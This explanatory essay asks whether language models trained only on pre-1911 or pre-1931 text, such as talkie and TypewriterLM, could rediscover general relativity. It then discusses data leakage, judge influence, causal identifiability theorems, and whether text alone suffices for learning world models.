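Hla used a modern language model to judge the answers. He reported partial successes on the photoelectric effect, but doubted that the tested model understood what it had written. His doubt seems reasonable, because a model could say that light comes in particles just by repeating Newton's theory, which nineteenth-century books still discussed. Working out that each particle's energy depends on the light's frequency would be more impressive, because that leads to numerical predictions that physicists can check.

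The model card reports a physics score of 0.58 for this version and notes that a later version did better. Hla took this version from the training step with the highest score. If scores vary randomly from step to step, the highest one is partly due to luck. The model can also handle only 2,048 tokens, so the puzzle, the reasoning and the answer must together fit into about 1,500 words.

### talkie and its modern twin

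In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a much larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation, so any consistent difference between the two should come from the training text.

The twin does better than talkie on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappears when the researchers leave out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Training on older text helps with questions about the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models with questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. On the knowledge and inference questions, talkie gave the highest probability to the right answer 44% of the time, compared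 with 34% for its twin.

Poor transcription probably explains some of the remaining gap. All of talkie's training data was originally on paper, and software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned "the" into "^he" and ran other words together. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on machine-scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If that means each token is worth 70% of a clean one, talkie's 260 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 180 billion clean ones. The number of tokens a model needs therefore depends partly on how accurately the text was transcribed.

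The most direct test of whether talkie could learn something newer than its training data used Python, a programming language from the 1990s. Levine and colleagues showed historical and modern models of various sizes a few Python functions, then asked them to write a new one. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, though they slowly improved with more training computation. Their only correct solutions were one-line programs and small changes to the examples.

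In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts, talkie could easily have succeeded by luck. A model that made this change in only 3% of its attempts would have a 95% chance of making it at least once.

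They also measured how well talkie predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its loss per byte (roughly, per letter) rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A similar test on 2,344 events included a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose loss stayed fairly flat. The cut-off must therefore be largely working, since descriptions of later events are not simply harder to predict.

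These results don't show how well a model can forecast. Talkie would assign a low probability to a description of the Moon landing partly because it contains unfamiliar names and words. A better test would compare its predictions for real and invented events described in equally familiar language.

### Later facts in old documents

Some later facts still got into the training data. They can enter through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War and state that Germany was divided after it. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes adds modern facts to the text.

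*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes more precautions, taken with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion weights. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, and made about 2.6 passes through the result in training. The model could still answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals and other serials that began before 1913. The catalogue listed each series by its first year, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter.

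To measure how common such leaks are, they asked several models about 1,744 historical events. By a lenient standard, the fine-tuned talkie could explain 53% of events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it. For one fine-tuned version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20% and 0.6%. The low rates for later events are encouraging, but the models also failed to explain many earlier events. A model that can explain only 20% of events before its cut-off would probably also fail to explain many later events that had leaked into its training data.

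A few leaked documents could invalidate the Hassabis test, even if leakage is low on average. Suppose 10,000 later documents that discuss general relativity are mixed into a collection, and a filter catches 99.9% of them. Ten remain, and a model might learn the theory from one clear explanation. Asking the model about famous events wouldn't detect this leak, but researchers who have the training text can search it for the source of a suspicious answer, as Luo and colleagues did.

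### Help from modern models and from the prompt

After pretraining, a model only continues text, so researchers usually fine-tune it to answer questions. Levine and colleagues began with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained talkie to produce answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated more highly, and finished with conversations between talkie and another modern model. After this process, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in listicles, which shows how easily fine-tuning can introduce modern habits.

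A judge's knowledge of physics can compromise a physics test, although a modern style does not. A judge with knowledge of quantum theory may reward a vague answer because it resembles the right one, and training on those rewards makes similar answers more likely. As in the guessing game, ten yes-or-no verdicts could be enough to identify one theory among 1,024. The risk is greater for GPT-1900 than for talkie, because GPT-1900's reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning about the same puzzles used in the test.

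Luo and colleagues limited this influence by allowing TypewriterLM's training answers to use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus common words such as "the". Some later influence remained, because a modern model wrote the first 1,000 questions. The restriction seems to have done little harm. In a comparison of general answers, a modern judge preferred TypewriterLM's best version to GPT-1900 46.5% of the time, although GPT-1900 had learned from answers that modern models wrote without such a restriction.

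Prompts can also help by showing the model which facts matter. Suppose the physics of 1911 included 1,000 puzzling facts, and three of them together pointed to general relativity. There are about 166 million ways to choose three facts from 1,000, so a prompt that presents the right three supplies about 27 bits of the discovery. Each of GPT-1900's puzzles helps in this way by presenting an observation that turned out to be important, so the model doesn't have to find it among those that led nowhere.

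The writer Robin Sloan suggests starting with an easier discovery. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits correspond to George Boole's algebra of logic. Two switches one after the other let current through only if both are closed, which matches "and", while two switches side by side match "or". In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (2026), Sloan describes asking talkie whether circuits might correspond in any way to Boole's logic, and the answer was "I think not."

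Sloan says this wasn't a fair test, because nobody has trained talkie to reason at length. The question also contained both halves of Shannon's idea, so a "yes" would have meant little. A more informative test would be to ask talkie for a systematic way to simplify complicated switching circuits, and see whether it suggests Boole's algebra without being prompted.

### Was there enough evidence in 1911?

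Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks today's language models would fail the test even if no later knowledge had leaked into their training data. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that there was too little evidence for anyone to have found general relativity by looking for patterns in it.

Newton's theory fitted nearly every measurement. Its one known failure was that Mercury's orbit, which slowly rotates, did so about 43 arcseconds per century faster than predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds around the Sun in that time, so the error was less than one part in ten million. A learner trying to reduce its average error would have gained almost nothing from a new theory. Astronomers had instead suggested that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, was disturbing the orbit.

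Deduction couldn't supply the theory either, because it only draws conclusions from axioms, and Einstein needed new ones. According to Zahavy, he found them by imagining physical experiences. Someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. Someone in a box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects, which he called the equivalence principle. Zahavy doubts that a model can find such axioms from text alone, and suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in.

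The main reply is that the premises of general relativity were in print by 1911. Physicists had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and Einstein's special relativity, which covers motion without gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Loránd Eötvös had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that makes an object hard to accelerate equals the mass that gravity pulls on.

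Einstein published the equivalence principle in a review article in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cut-off therefore wouldn't need to invent the principle, which Zahavy considers the crucial jump. It would need to recognise the principle's importance and find the equations, and Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive those if given Einstein's assumptions. Testing whether a model could make the jump would require training text that stops before 1907.

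Zahavy's argument about Mercury is also weaker than it looks, because an error's importance depends on how precisely people can measure it. If astronomers knew the extra rotation to within about 2 arcseconds, an error of 43 arcseconds would be more than 20 times the uncertainty. A learner that used Newton's prediction and assumed measurement errors follow a bell curve would lose over 300 bits on this one result.

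The signal was strong, but it also had much simpler explanations than general relativity. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. A learner looking for the shortest description would probably try this, or Vulcan, long before it tried curved space. Zahavy makes a similar point about Vulcan. General relativity becomes attractive only if the learner must also make gravity consistent with special relativity, which Hall's change doesn't do.

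The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can pick out the right premises from everything else in print, including many ideas that led nowhere. Zahavy's paper doesn't establish that language models can't do this, because it shows only how one person made the discovery, and there may be other routes. The existing models' training data may not even contain the premises. Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English text, while Einstein and many of the people he relied on published in German.

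### What a success or a failure would show

The bending of light provides a way to check a model's success without depending on a sympathetic judge. Einstein's 1911 paper predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. His full theory of 1915 gives about 1.7, and measurements during a 1919 eclipse supported that value. A model that only repeated the 1911 paper would get 0.83. One that derived 1.7 from equations it could justify would have gone beyond its sources, provided that the number hadn't leaked into its training text and that the researchers reported all its failed attempts.

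If a model trained only on text up to 1911 discovered general relativity, it would be the strongest evidence so far that existing records can imply a major theory without further observations. It would also put an upper bound on the data needed for such a discovery. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, and a collection ending in 1911 would be smaller. Frontier models train on at least ten trillion. Under Hassabis's criterion, the same bound would apply to AGI. Under a broader definition it wouldn't, because a system could discover general relativity and still be unable to learn many ordinary jobs.

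A failure would be much harder to interpret, because a model that gives a poor answer to one prompt hasn't had a chance comparable to Einstein's. He took eight years to get from the equivalence principle to the final equations. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann nearly found them, but rejected the right approach because they wrongly believed it contradicted Newton's theory for weak gravity.

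Existing models are also too weak for their failures to mean much. Luo and colleagues tested them on easy school-science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text | Weights | Tokens collected | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% |

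Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion weights, scored 77.4%. Unfamiliar wording may explain part of the difference. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from another test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, but no successor larger than their 13-billion-parameter model seems to have appeared. Underwood and colleagues still used that model in their September comparison, and found that historical models couldn't match commercial ones at writing their own answers.

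A modern twin could help explain why a historical model failed. Researchers could give the twin the same evidence and ask it to derive the same result. If it also failed, despite being trained on text about general relativity, then models of that size probably can't handle the physics. If it succeeded, the historical model more likely lacked something in the later text.

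## What existing data cannot determine

The Hassabis test would give a model everything physicists had published by 1911. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks an ideal reasoner would need far less. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. If he is right, today's models use only a tiny part of the information in their data. But even a perfect reasoner can't answer a question if the data would be the same whichever answer were true.

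### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky uses a story to argue that a mind with enough time to think about each frame could learn far more from our own video than we do. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture of another universe. Similar pictures follow at ten-year intervals. For the senders, the pictures are frames of a video. From just three of them, physicists work out how many dimensions the other universe has and much of how its objects move.

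Detecting acceleration requires at least three video frames. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls 5.4 mm between the first and second frames and 16.3 mm between the second and third, so it must be speeding up.

Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Even so, if general relativity took 1,000 bits to write down, 1,000 perfectly informative bits could pick it out from every other theory of that length. A small uncompressed webcam frame has more than enough bits, at over 7 million, but most of them may have nothing to do with which theory is true.

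In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked through what the frames would contain. He agrees that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few. If the apple turns slightly, markings near its centre move further than those near its edge, which suggests that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. But the returns diminish quickly, and once 20 frames have shown a constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing.

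The gravitational attraction between objects in view is much too weak to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. In a vacuum, each would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, which is about a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. (titotal's post gives an acceleration ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure against air currents, and titotal says nobody could do that experiment by accident.

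Many theories besides Newton's fit the frames of a falling apple. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall as Newton did, the reasoner would have to suppose that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple is out of view.

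Even then, the frames wouldn't show how the attraction depends on distance. Over a one-metre drop, gravity increases by about one part in 3 million under Newton's inverse-square law and one part in 2 million under an inverse-cube law. General relativity's corrections to Newton's theory near the Earth's surface are roughly one part in a billion.

At the end of his post, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity, so a reasoner who deduced either from the pictures would have been wrong about how the scene worked.

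One possible reply comes from Yudkowsky's story, in which an ideal reasoner simulates every simple universe and checks which of them contain the images it has seen. The mere existence of apples, or of people who draw them, could then be evidence about physics. Nobody can do this calculation, so nobody knows how strong that evidence would be.

### Having a hypothesis and having grounds to prefer it

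The two writers partly disagree about what the claim means. titotal takes it to mean that the superintelligence would consider Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be "under direct consideration", though perhaps not as the dominant hypothesis. titotal accepts that an AI might write down the equations while exploring mathematics, but says a monkey with a typewriter could do that too.

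Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is easy to satisfy. Solomonoff's predictor would have a computable version of general relativity as a hypothesis before the first frame. It is more useful to ask whether the frames give it a reason to prefer that theory. Bayes' rule separates the two questions:

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid N)}$$

Here $G$ is general relativity, $N$ is Newton's theory and $D$ is the data. The first fraction on the right compares how plausible the two theories were before the data, and the second compares how well they predict the data.

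If general relativity takes 100 more bits to describe than Newton's theory, it starts out $2^{100}$ times less probable. Both theories predict the webcam frames equally well, so the last fraction is 1, and three million frames would leave the odds unchanged. Mercury's orbit could take at least 300 more bits to encode under Newton's theory, which would shift the odds to at least $2^{200}$ to 1 in favour of general relativity.

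### When unlimited data leave a question open

An explanation is identifiable from a certain kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. For example, a few flips can't show whether a coin is biased, but enough flips will. When an explanation isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't single it out.

Cause and effect provide the simplest example. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they exercise and whether they sleep well.

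| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise | 40 | 10 |
| Don't exercise | 20 | 30 |

Half of the people exercise, and perhaps exercise raises the chance of sleeping well from 40% to 80%. This would produce exactly the numbers in the table.

Or perhaps good sleep gives people the energy to exercise. In that case, 60% sleep well for other reasons, and sleeping well raises the chance of exercising from 25% to two thirds. This also produces exactly the numbers in the table. The same is true of any table with two variables, because a joint probability can always be split in either order:

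$$P(a,b) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b)$$

A survey of a billion people would therefore be no more help than a survey of 100. But an intervention could distinguish the two explanations. Getting everyone to exercise would raise the share who sleep well from 60% to 80% if exercise improves sleep, and leave it at 60% if it doesn't. A trial in which 100 randomly chosen people took up exercise would have about a 98% chance of showing which explanation is right.

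### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three layers. "Seeing" covers which things tend to occur together, "doing" covers what would happen if someone intervened, and "imagining" covers what would have happened if things had gone differently. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Under this theorem, if someone picked a causal model at random, the chance that answers at one layer would determine all the answers at the next would be zero.

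One of their examples is a drug that lowers most patients' chance of survival, though the records make it look helpful. A quarter of patients are resistant to the disease. Nearly all of them develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually respond by prescribing the drug. As a result, 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and 70% would survive without it. All other patients die if they take it, but 30% would survive without it.

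Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose half of the patients who get a treatment survive, and so do half of those who don't. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the population and kill the other half, who would have lived without it. A trial of any size would give the same result in both cases, so it couldn't show whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it.

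As Bareinboim and colleagues stress, it is still possible to learn about causes from observations, but the theorem means that the learner has to add assumptions. For example, flat batteries and empty fuel tanks are unrelated across all cars, but both are more common in cars that won't start. If failing to start caused both problems, they would tend to occur together. Records of enough cars can therefore rule out that explanation, assuming that no coincidence exactly hides a real relationship.

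*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) likewise describes the field as needing assumptions beyond those for studying associations. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses a different mathematical definition of "almost never" and also finds that causal inference without assumptions is possible only in exceptional cases.

### Hidden factors

Without further assumptions, a learner also can't identify the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a photograph. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

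Suppose photographs of cups vary in size, $s$, and brightness, $b$, and the two are independent and follow standard bell curves. Now define

$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The mixtures $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A model that treats $u$ and $v$ as the basic factors can generate exactly the same photographs as one that uses size and brightness, but changing $u$ alone changes both the size and the brightness of the cup. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist, and it isn't limited to bell curves.

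Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods for separating factors. Random starting points and settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels that gave the true factors, the researchers couldn't tell which models had succeeded. They also found no evidence that separating the factors reduced the data needed for later tasks. But they noted that real data may have structure that helps a learner with suitable assumptions.

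Text supplies some of the missing labels. English has separate words for size and brightness but no common word for their sum, so training a model on captions as well as pictures can push it toward the factors that people use.

### Text as a record of experiments

A language model learns passively in pretraining, but its training text contains evidence about interventions because it describes many things that people did on purpose. A report of a drug trial describes what happened when researchers decided who got the drug. A programmer may write that changing one line fixed a crash, and a cook may write that adding less water made a better loaf. Textbooks also include the results of experiments like Cavendish's, so a model that has read them has much more evidence than a superintelligence that has seen only an apple.

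The causal hierarchy theorem is compatible with this. Under the theorem, a learner needs knowledge about interventions to answer questions about them, but it doesn't have to carry out the interventions itself. A reliable report of one trial could settle the question about exercise and sleep.

Text covers only the interventions that someone tried and wrote about. Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked than one that failed. A sentence such as "exercise helps you sleep" may come from a trial, a survey or a guess, and a model can't always infer which. A corpus can therefore contain good evidence about some causes and almost none about others, even if it discusses both at length.

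### What a capable agent must have learned

These limits matter for AGI if general intelligence includes making good decisions after almost any change in the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system must know what causes what to do this. They show that someone who could observe such an agent's decisions after every change could reconstruct the causal relationships from them.

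The proof uses the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether a person will sleep well, given that researchers will make the person exercise with probability $q$ and otherwise keep them awake all night. If exercise improves sleep as described earlier, the chance of good sleep is $0.8q$, so a perfect agent starts betting on good sleep once $q$ exceeds 62.5%. If sleep affects exercise instead, the chance is $0.6q$ and the agent switches at about 83%, so the direction of causation can be inferred from the switching point.

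If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has errors. Richens and Everitt prove that these errors grow in proportion to the agent's losses when the losses are small.

So an agent can't learn to adapt in this way if its data don't identify the causes. Without further assumptions, no number of surveys like the one above would be enough on their own. But that kind of adaptation requires coping with changes to every variable that affects the outcome, which people often fail to do. A doctor can be generally intelligent and still be wrong about why a medicine works. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended.

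A follow-up deals with agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of several steps. They show how to extract a model of the environment from such an agent's choices alone. If an action leads to some outcome with probability $P$, the extracted estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

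$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and $\delta$ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. Suppose the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. For an outcome with a probability of 50%, the estimate is within 11 percentage points if the agent can manage goals of 50 steps, and within 2.4 points if it can manage 1,000. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model at all.

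This theorem requires an agent to have less causal knowledge than the earlier theorem does. If two things change at the same time, even an agent that pursues every goal perfectly may not have learned which causes the other. Pursuing new goals in a familiar world therefore takes less knowledge than adapting to a changed world, so a definition of AGI that covers only the first may require less data. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its environment, which is impossible in the real world.

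Neither theorem establishes how much data an agent needs to acquire this knowledge, or that it has to gather the data itself. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that learned from recordings of random actions. With longer recordings, the agents could pursue longer goals and the models extracted from the agents became more accurate, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. A record of varied actions and their results was enough in this simple case.

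### Is text too poor a source?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think AI should rely much less on human data and more on what agents learn from their own interactions and observations. They make this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises.

The results on causation support part of their case. An agent that can act can choose the experiment that distinguishes between its remaining explanations, whereas a reader depends on someone having already done it. Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents will need to learn some things on the spot, because nobody can build an accurate model of every environment in advance. But they note that the speed of the environment limits this kind of learning. A program can play millions of chess games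 in a day, but a ten-year drug study takes ten years however fast the computer is.

Yann LeCun compares training text with the far larger stream of data a child receives through its eyes. He also argues that people rarely write down what everyone already knows about the physical world. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explained this and that even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn it from text. LeCun still thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, the magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026.

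The usual reply is that language models are better grounded than critics expected, meaning their words correspond more closely to real things. They soon answered questions like the one about the table correctly. Researchers have found a map of the world inside one model and the state of an Othello board inside another. The people who wrote the training text could see and touch things, so their writing reflects the physical world even where it doesn't explain it. By 2024 language models did well on tests of causal reasoning, though Richens and Everitt note that researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning about causes.

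The evidence is strongly against LeCun's prediction about the table, but a weaker version of his view could still be true. Text may be enough to learn most general facts about the physical world, but a very inefficient way to learn them. It also probably lacks fine detail, such as exactly how hard to grip an egg. A robot with a pressure sensor could learn that from a few eggs, while the information might not appear anywhere in a library of cookery books.

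LeCun favours systems with an explicit model of the world, and Richens and colleagues say their theorem strengthens the case for such designs. But the theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, so a language model that capable would also have to contain a world model. The theorem doesn't show whether video or text is better for learning one.

### Facts that no inference can supply

Some facts cannot be determined by any reasoner because nothing in its data depends on them. Many of these facts are about events that left no trace. If a fisherman ate bread one morning in 1412, and all existing data would be the same if he had eaten porridge, no analysis can show what he ate. Events that nobody wrote about can still leave physical traces, such as ash in polar ice from an ancient eruption. But someone has to drill out the ice and measure it before any dataset can include that evidence.

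Constants that nobody has measured are another example. In Newton's theory, the pull between two masses depends on the gravitational constant, $G$, but doubling $G$ and halving every mass in the solar system would leave every planet's orbit unchanged. Centuries of astronomical records therefore couldn't separate $G$ from the mass of the Sun. Cavendish's balance let physicists separate the two because he knew the masses of the balls. A deeper theory might one day allow physicists to calculate $G$, but until then the value has to come from measurement.

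Existing data may not determine the result of an experiment that nobody has done. A reasoner can often predict the result from existing theories, sometimes with great confidence. But if two theories fit all the existing data and disagree about the new experiment, the reasoner can only estimate how likely each result is. Before the 1919 eclipse, for example, a physicist might have had good theoretical reasons to trust Einstein's final figure for the bending of starlight, but only a measurement could confirm it.

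An AGI doesn't need to know all these facts in advance, since people don't either. It needs to recognise when its data can't answer a question and work out what measurement would. It could learn much of that skill from existing text, which describes how people such as Cavendish did this. But using the skill to find a new fact requires new data.
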